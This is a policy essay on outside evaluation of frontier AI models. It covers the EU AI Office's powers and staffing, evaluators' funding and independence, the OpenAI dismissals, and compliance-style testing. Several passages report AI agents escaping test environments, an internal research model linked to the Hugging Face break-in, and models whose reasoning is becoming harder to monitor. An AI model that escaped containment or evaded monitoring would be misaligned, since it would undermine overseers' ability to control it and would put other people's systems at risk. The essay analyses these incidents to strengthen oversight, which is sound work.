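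It is less clear whether evaluators could question the developer's staff. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises, but these relate to AI systems (products built on models) under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. Article 2 of the Regulation mentions employees' access to the model but does not mention evaluators' access to staff. Evaluators who could read the code but not talk to the engineers might miss unrecorded habits and worries, which embedded assessments are useful for finding.

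### Models that nobody has released

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This could leave out some of the models regulators most want to examine. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duties in Article 55 apply once a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI had attributed the Hugging Face break-in mainly to an internal research model it never released.

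According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, legal experts doubt that the Act applies to these testing incidents. A Commission official argued that it could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. This reading makes sense as policy, because an attack does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But a developer could fairly reply that the legislators chose to exempt research, and a court might agree.

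Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to its page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission therefore learns about some models before release and may be able to raise concerns early, but its power to demand access to a model that a company uses only internally remains uncertain. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a separate transition period, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

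### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's company represents model developers in the EU.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave external evaluators and what they did with outside recommendations. It also asked how they monitored models after release and how they prevented people or AI from stealing them. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that not every developer received a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

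In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said the Commission had asked around ten companies about safety, including OpenAI, Anthropic and firms from China. The Commission sent guidance with the questions on how external evaluation should work. She said that evaluating such advanced models takes great expertise and enough time. If the guidance sets a minimum for either, it could help evaluators more than the questions do, because a developer that fell short would know what the regulator had expected.

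Accounts differ on whether a company can be fined for ignoring a first request. According to Mätzler, the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies are legally required to answer but risk a fine for silence only after a second request. Mondaq describes fines for ignoring a request without distinguishing between first and second requests. The companies answered, so the difference hasn't mattered yet.

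On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. The questions covered how many incidents had happened, how they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

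Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company with a legal duty to answer truthfully still can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, which is a good reason to follow written questions with an evaluation.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to unnamed sources quoted by Bloomberg and cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A spokesperson said the Commission had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission therefore appears not to have used the access powers in Article 2 yet.

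The slow start is partly deliberate. The Commission calls its informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue takes few resources and can clear up misunderstandings quickly, but the regulator learns mainly what the developer chooses to share.

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy organisations, have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary of their open letter, they argue that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results for itself.

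### The staff to use these powers

Shortly before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. tportal, citing Politico, gave a figure of 37. AP reported that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people. The similar number suggests that AP may have been describing the same unit, but it could also have meant new posts. Even with 38 more people, the unit would fall well short of the 100 safety staff that the experts who led the drafting of the Code had called for.

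The unit has 36 people, or fewer than four for each of the ten or so companies that received the safety questions. The same staff also have to hold the dialogues, read the developers' reports and follow up incidents. METR has six people at Anthropic alone, and the unit would need 60 to place that many at each of ten companies.

The unit has also had trouble recruiting, according to tportal, and had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience as an EU official but no direct background in AI safety. That need not be a problem if enough of his staff have that background, since running investigations also takes legal and administrative skill.

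The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes as an advisory body. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, partly to support testing and evaluation. The panel can issue alerts, and the Commission can appoint its members to evaluate a model without holding an open selection. This would help with a few important cases. But the panel members are advisers rather than full-time testers, so adding them to the 36 staff would greatly overstate the Office's capacity.

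More testers would still need a standard for judging the results. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the AI Office depends too much on definitions that developers set for themselves. Lena's example is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes in its capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI assumed that the model could have done the task but declined. This is a cautious assumption, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a lower capability score for the same behaviour.

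Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements, and ask each developer to explain its choices. This would make reports easier to compare without forcing everyone to use the same method. It would also give the unit an easy way to decide where to look first, by spotting developers whose choices differed from everyone else's. The AI Office would still have to test some models to check whether developers had described their choices accurately.

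### Testing by agreement

UK AISI and CAISI lack legal powers comparable to the AI Office's, yet they appear to have examined far more frontier models. For example, UK AISI has tested models without safeguards, and CAISI has attacked ChatGPT Agent. Developers benefit from this work because they learn about weaknesses before criminals find them.

The EU and Britain had different access to Anthropic's Mythos in the spring of 2026, when governments were worried about the model's hacking ability. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that only UK AISI had been able to test it directly. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its own new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times without agreeing on access. Commission officials were due to visit San Francisco at the end of May to ask for access to Mythos, according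 to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

The Commission's powers to demand access had not yet taken effect. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that once they did, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". A power can affect negotiations even if nobody uses it, because the developer knows what may follow a refusal.

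Britain cannot make such a threat. Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, as Martino Lena notes, although the institute had tested earlier Mythos models. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Lena accepts that both decisions could have been made in good faith. But an institute that depends on developers' goodwill can lose access just before a new model reaches customers. It can still test the public version afterwards, within the limits of black-box access.

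The gaps in voluntary testing are also unlikely to be random, because a developer has the most reason to refuse when a launch is urgent or when it expects an embarrassing result. The models that government institutes have tested may therefore give too favourable a picture of the industry. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download and test them without the developer's agreement.

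Some testing should arguably stay voluntary. Engineers may talk more freely to an institute that helps them fix problems than to a regulator that can fine their employer, and lawyers will want to check every answer in a formal investigation. The EU could reduce this problem by continuing to rely on cooperation for routine tests and using its powers when a developer refuses or gives unconvincing answers. That only works if developers believe the Commission could carry out a demanding evaluation at short notice, and they have little reason to believe this yet because it has 36 staff and has not completed a case.

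### EU teams inside laboratories

The AI Office is considering how evaluators could work inside developers for longer periods. On 27 November 2026, it published the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 online workshop on embedded evaluation. Its questions cover what access evaluators should have, how long they should stay, what they may publish, and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay their findings.

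Although the workshop won't create a duty to host evaluators, it could affect what the existing rules require, because the Code repeatedly refers to the state of the art. If the AI Office concluded that embedded evaluation had become the best available way to assess some risks, a signatory that relied only on remote testing would need to justify that choice more fully.

In October 2026, Hungary proposed going much further, with an EU Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) whose experts could join the development and testing of advanced models. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that the team could assess risks and slow or stop the development of models it considered dangerous. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* adds that frontier laboratories would be required to host independent evaluators. According to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, Hungary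 also wants the evaluators to be vetted and security-cleared in advance, which would save time when an incident happens.

Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argued for the plan again when EU ministers met on 1 December. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just published an essay that also called for involving outside experts in development and testing. Tanács said that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives. Other governments support parts of the plan. Finland and Estonia have asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

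Some of Hungary's plan may be possible under existing law. Article 2 of the Regulation already lets the Commission demand the access that employees have, so an EU team could examine a particular model for a stated purpose and a limited time. A permanent team with the power to stop development would probably need new legislation. The Act's strongest measures concern whether a model can be on the EU market, and its definition of a model excludes those used for research before release.

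OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models mainly in the United States, and even with a new law, the EU could not easily send inspectors into an American office against a company's wishes. It could require companies to admit inspectors as a condition of access to European customers, but a company that used a dangerous model only internally, and sold nothing based on it in Europe, would have little to lose by refusing. Forcing that company to admit inspectors would take American law or an international agreement, which Tanács also called for.

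## Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Even where rules call for outside evaluation, the developer usually chooses the evaluator, and sometimes pays for the work too. An evaluator in that position can publish nothing false and still make a model look safer than it is. It might choose a milder word, drop a finding it can't fully prove, or avoid a subject that the developer would rather not discuss. Readers can't observe these decisions, but they can check the conditions that influence them:

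- Income: who pays for the evaluation, and how much of the evaluator's future income depends on the developer.
- Selection: who picks the evaluator.
- Scope and method: who decides what the evaluator examines, and how.
- Publication: who can delay, change or block the report.
- Personal ties: whether the evaluator's staff own shares in the developer, have worked there or may want to.
- Retaliation: what the developer can do to evaluators who criticise it, and to employees who help them.

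### Income

The evaluators working with the leading companies in 2026 pay for their work in very different ways.

| Evaluator | Type | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose | Asks the organisations it works for to pay market rates |
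| Faculty, part of Accenture | Commercial | Anthropic pays for its evaluation of Anthropic |
| Vals AI | Start-up | Announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 |

METR's funding has grown quickly. CNBC (2026) reports that in August METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. OpenAI did not pay METR for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses large numbers of free tokens from the companies it evaluates, and a developer could withdraw these.

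Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair price for their work, as they would in an established industry. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome of an evaluation, and any separate grant or investment from an organisation it evaluates.

These rules address bribes but not the evaluator's interest in keeping the developer as a client. Suppose an evaluator has a contract with a developer that is worth $1 million a year and would normally last another five years. If a harsh report makes the developer 20 percentage points more likely to end the contract now, publishing it costs the evaluator $1 million on average, and the evaluator can be aware of this without anyone mentioning it.

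Donors can influence evaluators too, mainly through the choice of risks to study. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group whose independence conditions many researchers have endorsed. He argues that many of its twelve members grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement whose donors are especially concerned about threats to humanity's survival. These donors may be keener to fund tests of loss of control than tests of, say, manipulation. They might also welcome alarming results, which would bias evaluators in the opposite direction from a developer's funding.

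A shortage of money can also narrow an evaluation, even if no funder prefers a particular result. One evaluator told Axios that to test responsibly whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

### Evidence from other audits

Financial auditing has long had the same problem, since companies pay their own auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that empirical research on financial audits finds a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management. Its main example is Enron, which also paid its auditor millions in consulting fees.

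One scandal can't show how much payment influences auditors. Comparing many audits is also difficult, because companies with something to hide may seek out lenient auditors. A randomized experiment on pollution audits provides a cleaner test. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, which involved 473 factories in Gujarat, India.

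Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For about half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other teams remeasure some of the pollution. Auditors in the normal system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

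This is good evidence that reforming payment and assignment together can make auditors more honest. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers also introduced the repeat measurements. These were probably important, and AI evaluation has no real equivalent to a second team measuring the smoke from a chimney, because nobody has a true figure for how dangerous a model is. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Similar reforms would probably make AI evaluators more honest too, but the 80% figure doesn't carry over.

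### Selection and scope

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns that AI evaluation could repeat a structural mistake made in rating bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she says the mistake let sellers of bonds effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

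Developers can gain from shopping around for an evaluator even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a particular danger, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that picks one at random has a 20% chance of a clean report. A developer that could predict who would miss the danger would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5), because it would need only one of the five to miss it. No developer can predict this perfectly, but evaluators' specialities and earlier reports give it a fair idea of what each is likely to notice.

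A developer that controls the scope of an evaluation has a similar advantage, because an honest answer to a narrow question can distract from a larger one. Confidentiality rules can also narrow the scope. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes two measures that came up in negotiations in October 2026. Under one, developers' employees would watch embedded evaluators at work. The other would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

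Having a company employee sit in on interviews and limiting each evaluator to one company would both help protect trade secrets. But an engineer may not want to speak frankly in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't easily tell whether that company's monitoring is worse than its competitors'. One compromise would be to let evaluators move between companies but make them leave their notes behind.

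### The right to publish

Anthropic's chief executive said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of these people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October, a week before the company announced its agreement with METR.

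Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already worked with controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they matter more here because the confidential information may itself be evidence that a model is dangerous.

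METR has been unusually open about how such pressure affects its work. In a footnote to its report on the use of AI inside four companies, METR discloses that any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left when the results looked bad. METR also challenged redactions only when it had relatively strong reasons, and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment.

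METR attributes some of these choices to its need for strong working relationships with developers. Reuters reported that, after the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had also influenced their judgement about what to write and redact.

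METR took no money from OpenAI, but refusing payment isn't enough to make an evaluator independent, because it still needs the developer to give it access next time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they "have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

### Shares, jobs and other personal ties

Many people who can evaluate frontier models learned how at the companies that build them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees may own shares they can't yet sell. They would lose money if their report lowered the company's value. They may also have an interest in making its competitors look unsafe, so barring them only from evaluating their former employer would not fully solve the problem.

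Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one of the things an evaluator needs, which includes holding no equity in the company it evaluates. Apollo bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Both rules are sensible, and they are easy to check if evaluators publish a declaration of interests with each report.

Hopes of a future job or sale are harder to regulate than existing shareholdings. A researcher who might apply for a job at OpenAI next year has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. An organisation can have the same incentive. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but its owners now know roughly how much a good relationship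 with OpenAI could be worth.

Evaluators also have ties to each other. Bak-Coleman notes that METR board member Rajiv Dattani previously advised Transluce, and that the head of another evaluation group, Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and then at a philanthropic fund. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small, and they don't prove bias. But they mean that two evaluators who agree may be less independent of each other than readers assume, especially if one is checking the other's work.

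### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

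Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

The three also published a joint letter. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they had coordinated their outside communications with board members and senior executives. They also wrote that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and then told an executive about it.

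OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the letter described. It did not explain further, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

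The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employer may have good reasons not to publish an investigation's findings, and people who lose their jobs don't always know or disclose everything that counted against them. But OpenAI's most serious claim is the one nobody outside the company can check. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with specific concerns, which would have let them respond without making the details public.

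The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That did not happen, since METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. The damage to what evaluators can learn is harder to see. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing all three, employees who don't know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators nothing.

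OpenAI could reduce this fear by writing down what employees may discuss with evaluators and promising to give written reasons for any dismissal connected with such a conversation. A reviewer outside management could check the reasons without publishing them.

### Pooled money and assigned evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would both choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund would have $150 million a year, around twice METR's recent commitments.

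Capital spending is a slightly odd basis for the charge because a developer that rents its computers could pay much less than one that builds data centres, even if its models are just as dangerous. Spending on training would be fairer. A compulsory levy would also protect the fund better than voluntary contributions, which an unhappy company could threaten to withdraw.

Anthropic has said that money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Companies could start a small fund without waiting for a law, but its rules would have to stop contributors from vetoing the choice of evaluator.

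A regulator could instead assign evaluators from a list of qualified ones. This would stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators and, together with pooled payment, would come close to the Gujarat system. It would also make the choice political, because a government that wants its companies to win a technological race might prefer evaluators who rarely find problems. Publishing the criteria for each assignment, or choosing at random among suitable evaluators, would limit this risk.

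Neither pooled funding nor assigning evaluators to developers gives the evaluator access. A developer can delay answering questions from an assigned evaluator as easily as from one it hired. Both remedies therefore work best alongside a legal duty to cooperate, such as the one the EU places on developers when the Commission evaluates a model.

### The AI Office's scores

Accreditation means a trusted body checks an evaluator's skills and independence before the evaluator starts work. The EU's AI Office is developing something similar. On 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators, and on 21 October it published its response to their comments.

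The system would score evaluators on qualification and independence. According to the European Commission, qualification covers knowledge of the risk in question and skill in evaluation. Independence means freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants were broadly positive but raised concerns and asked for clarifications. Some suggested ways to score financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

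The scores would apply to evaluators that developers engage under the Code of Practice. The European Commission excluded its scientific panel from the workshop, along with the experts it can appoint to evaluate a model on its behalf.

A score is more useful than a pass or fail because most evaluators are only partly independent. But the way the AI Office combines the scores could matter more than the criteria. Suppose it gave marks out of ten and took the average. A highly qualified team with strong financial ties to the developer might get 10 for qualification and 2 for independence, for an average of 6. A competent and fairly independent team with 6 for each would get the same average. A minimum mark for each criterion would prevent a high mark for qualification from offsetting a serious conflict of interest.

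An evaluator's independence also depends on which developer it is evaluating. Accenture runs a joint business with Anthropic, for example, so it should probably score lower when evaluating Anthropic than when evaluating a company it has no dealings with. The AI Office would have to update the scores whenever such relationships changed. It could borrow from the EU's Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms. Under that law, according to NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, an auditor's independence depends partly on what services it provided to the platform in the previous 12 months.

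The AI Office chose the participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of the organisations it will score probably helped shape the criteria. This was hard to avoid, because few other people know the field well enough, but it is still a reason to publish the final scoring rules in full and let others challenge them.

### California's two laws

In September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on evaluators. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for "independent verification organizations", the bodies that would employ evaluators. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to host embedded evaluators and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

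The registry would help outsiders identify evaluators, and the standards could keep unqualified firms out of the market. Neither requires the state to choose or pay evaluators. If developers can still pick any approved organisation, they can look for the most lenient one, and organisations that want the work have a reason to be lenient.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which introduced the idea of these organisations in 2025, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on the large companies for income could "start rubber-stamping stuff". For oversight to prevent this, the state would need to check some of the evaluations, as the researchers in Gujarat did when they remeasured the pollution, and remove organisations that keep missing what others find.

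Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the laws. A company that already works with evaluators may want its competitors to do the same, so this support doesn't show that the laws are weak. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would bring verification organisations into federal law. Fathom helped draft some of the bill's language.

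### Published terms and a safe harbour

Publishing the contract is the easiest remedy. Readers could see who may redact the report, who can end the agreement and what happens to the evaluator's access afterwards. Developers could black out prices and security details. Evaluators would still be under pressure, and the contract would not reveal any unspoken hope of being invited back. But a company might hesitate to demand a veto over findings if it knew the public would read the clause.

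Some evaluators could test the public product without the developer's permission. They have no privileged access to lose, but their tests may break the product's terms of use, so the developer could close their accounts or sue them. A legal safe harbour would protect people who do such testing in good faith.

Security researchers already have some protection of this kind in the United States. In 2022, the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It was also designed for research into security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent.

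A broader safe harbour would need clear limits so that criminals could not use it as an excuse. Testers could register in advance, report serious findings to the developer first, and keep dangerous details secret. The safe harbour should not cover tests that let an agent reach other people's systems. Within those limits, testers with little reason to please the developer would produce useful evidence about safeguards. They would still have only black-box access, so the safe harbour could not replace agreements like METR's.

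### The risk of too few evaluators

The main argument against strict rules is that they could exclude most of the people capable of doing the work. METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees in October 2026. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that the safety arguments METR checks increasingly depend on details of how developers train their models. METR therefore needs people who might otherwise work for those developers, and has to compete with the developers on pay.

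A ban on all ties between evaluators and developers would be self-defeating, because embedded evaluators need an agreement with the developer to get access. Members of the AI Act's scientific panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. That rule is reasonable for advisers, but applied to evaluators it would disqualify METR, Apollo and every other evaluator that had signed such an agreement.

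Competence can also matter more than independence. Suppose a skilled team with ties to the developer has a 70% chance of finding a danger and an 80% chance of clearly reporting what it finds. It would warn the public 56% of the time. A completely independent but inexperienced team that has a 30% chance of finding the danger, and always reports it, would warn the public 30% of the time. The skilled team would have to withhold more than half of its findings before the public was better off with the independent team.

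This is a strong argument against banning former employees, but a weak one against most of the other conditions. An evaluator doesn't become less skilled by selling its shares, refusing payment that depends on the result, declaring its ties or having the final say over its conclusions, so regulators could require these immediately. For now, they could allow past employment and unrelated contracts if the evaluator discloses them and a second team without the same ties reviews the work. They could tighten the rules as more people learn to evaluate models.

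## When evaluation becomes a compliance exercise

A skilled and independent evaluator can do careful work that makes no difference, because the developer would have released the model whatever the evaluator found. This suggests that evaluation has become a compliance exercise if no plausible result would change a decision. That decision may be whether to release the model, delay its release, repair it, add safeguards or let employees use it.

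An evaluation matters only if the test can produce a bad result and someone acts on it. If a test has a 60% chance of flagging a dangerous model and the developer acts on flags half the time, the evaluation has a 30% chance of changing what happens to that model.

Outsiders can't tell from one passed evaluation whether a developer treats evaluation as a compliance exercise, because a sincere developer and a cynical one would both release a model that passed. They can learn more from whether the developer wrote down beforehand which result would lead to which decision, and from what it did after earlier bad results.

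### How a test can end up changing nothing

Developers may choose tests they expect to pass. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes "cosmetic compliance", in which a company appears to cooperate with an audit while choosing what to disclose. Innocent choices can have the same effect. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. On SecureBio's harder version, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

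OpenAI probably wasn't hiding the improvement, since SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. But the easier version may have been unable to show that the new model was better.

An auditor can also examine the wrong model, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". A developer runs many models at once, and the public flagship may be well controlled while an internal research model has broader permissions and fewer safeguards. A favourable finding about the flagship would then be true but would mislead readers about the company as a whole.

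Testing can also come too late to affect a decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The outside testers could still influence the public release, but not the decision to let staff use the model. Earlier testing is evidently possible, because xAI and Z.ai told the institute in 2025 that their outside tests had finished before broad internal use.

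Some thresholds have no stated consequence. The Institute's 2026 index describes xAI's thresholds as "effectively non-binding" because no procedure links crossing one to a deployment decision. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. The group also approves the threat models behind OpenAI's thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this arrangement 25% for third-party validation.

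Finally, a developer can move a threshold when a model gets close to it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. According to Martino Lena, it released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. A limit set just beyond Astra's result can't stop Astra's release, and will matter only if OpenAI holds back a later model that crosses it.

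Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold, such as new evidence that it measured the wrong thing. The change is easier to trust if the developer publishes its reasons before testing the next model.

### Reports that readers can't check

Reed and colleagues examined how three developers reported their tests for chemical and biological risks in spring 2025. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. They compared the description of each test with STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs to know. Two analysts separately scored most of the descriptions, and the companies could dispute the scores.

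Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. For their best-reported tests, the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. The o3 report's results ranged from 8 of 22 on one test to 11 of 20 on another.

One of the seven missing items was a concrete statement of what would have disproved the developer's conclusion about the model's capabilities. Such a statement is among the best evidence that a test could have changed a decision. The developers may have had private criteria, but readers could not check whether they had followed them.

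Leaving out a comparison can change what readers conclude from a correct score. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had roughly reached expert level.

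The study has limits. McCaslin had helped create the checklist, and it did not exist when the developers wrote their reports. Three reports are a small sample, and reporting may have improved since. But because the researchers picked unusually detailed reports, other developers' reports from that spring were probably worse.

Wider surveys have found similar gaps, mostly in documents about less advanced systems. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, checked 412 claims in 68 model cards from Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. About 38% of all claims were well supported, compared with 26% of safety claims. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only 4 of 30 leading AI agents had formal, published safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself. A document about the underlying model is a poor substitute,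 because an agent's tools and permissions affect what it can do.

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies instead of documents. In June 2026, a panel of seven experts assessed nine developers, and none scored above a C+ for risk assessment. The panel found that no company had run a trial with people to measure how much its flagship model helped them do something dangerous. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its own evaluations.

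The grades reflect the panel's judgement, and the Institute is an advocacy group that could not verify what the companies told it. A low grade may also mean a company did good work but kept it private. But the point about independent review agrees with a December 2025 assessment. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that outside checks covered whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. A developer could therefore break its own release rule without any outsider noticing.

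### Reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out the checklist that Reed and colleagues used. Under it, a developer should report which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would falsify its conclusions, and whether it registered those conditions in advance. The developer should also report how much time staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements about what they meant. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, Reed and colleagues give credit when a third party attests to it. The current version of the checklist covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, not red-teaming or trials with people.

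*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for describing the audit, including its assumptions and limitations, instead of the model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathers published results into a common format so readers can see what is missing.

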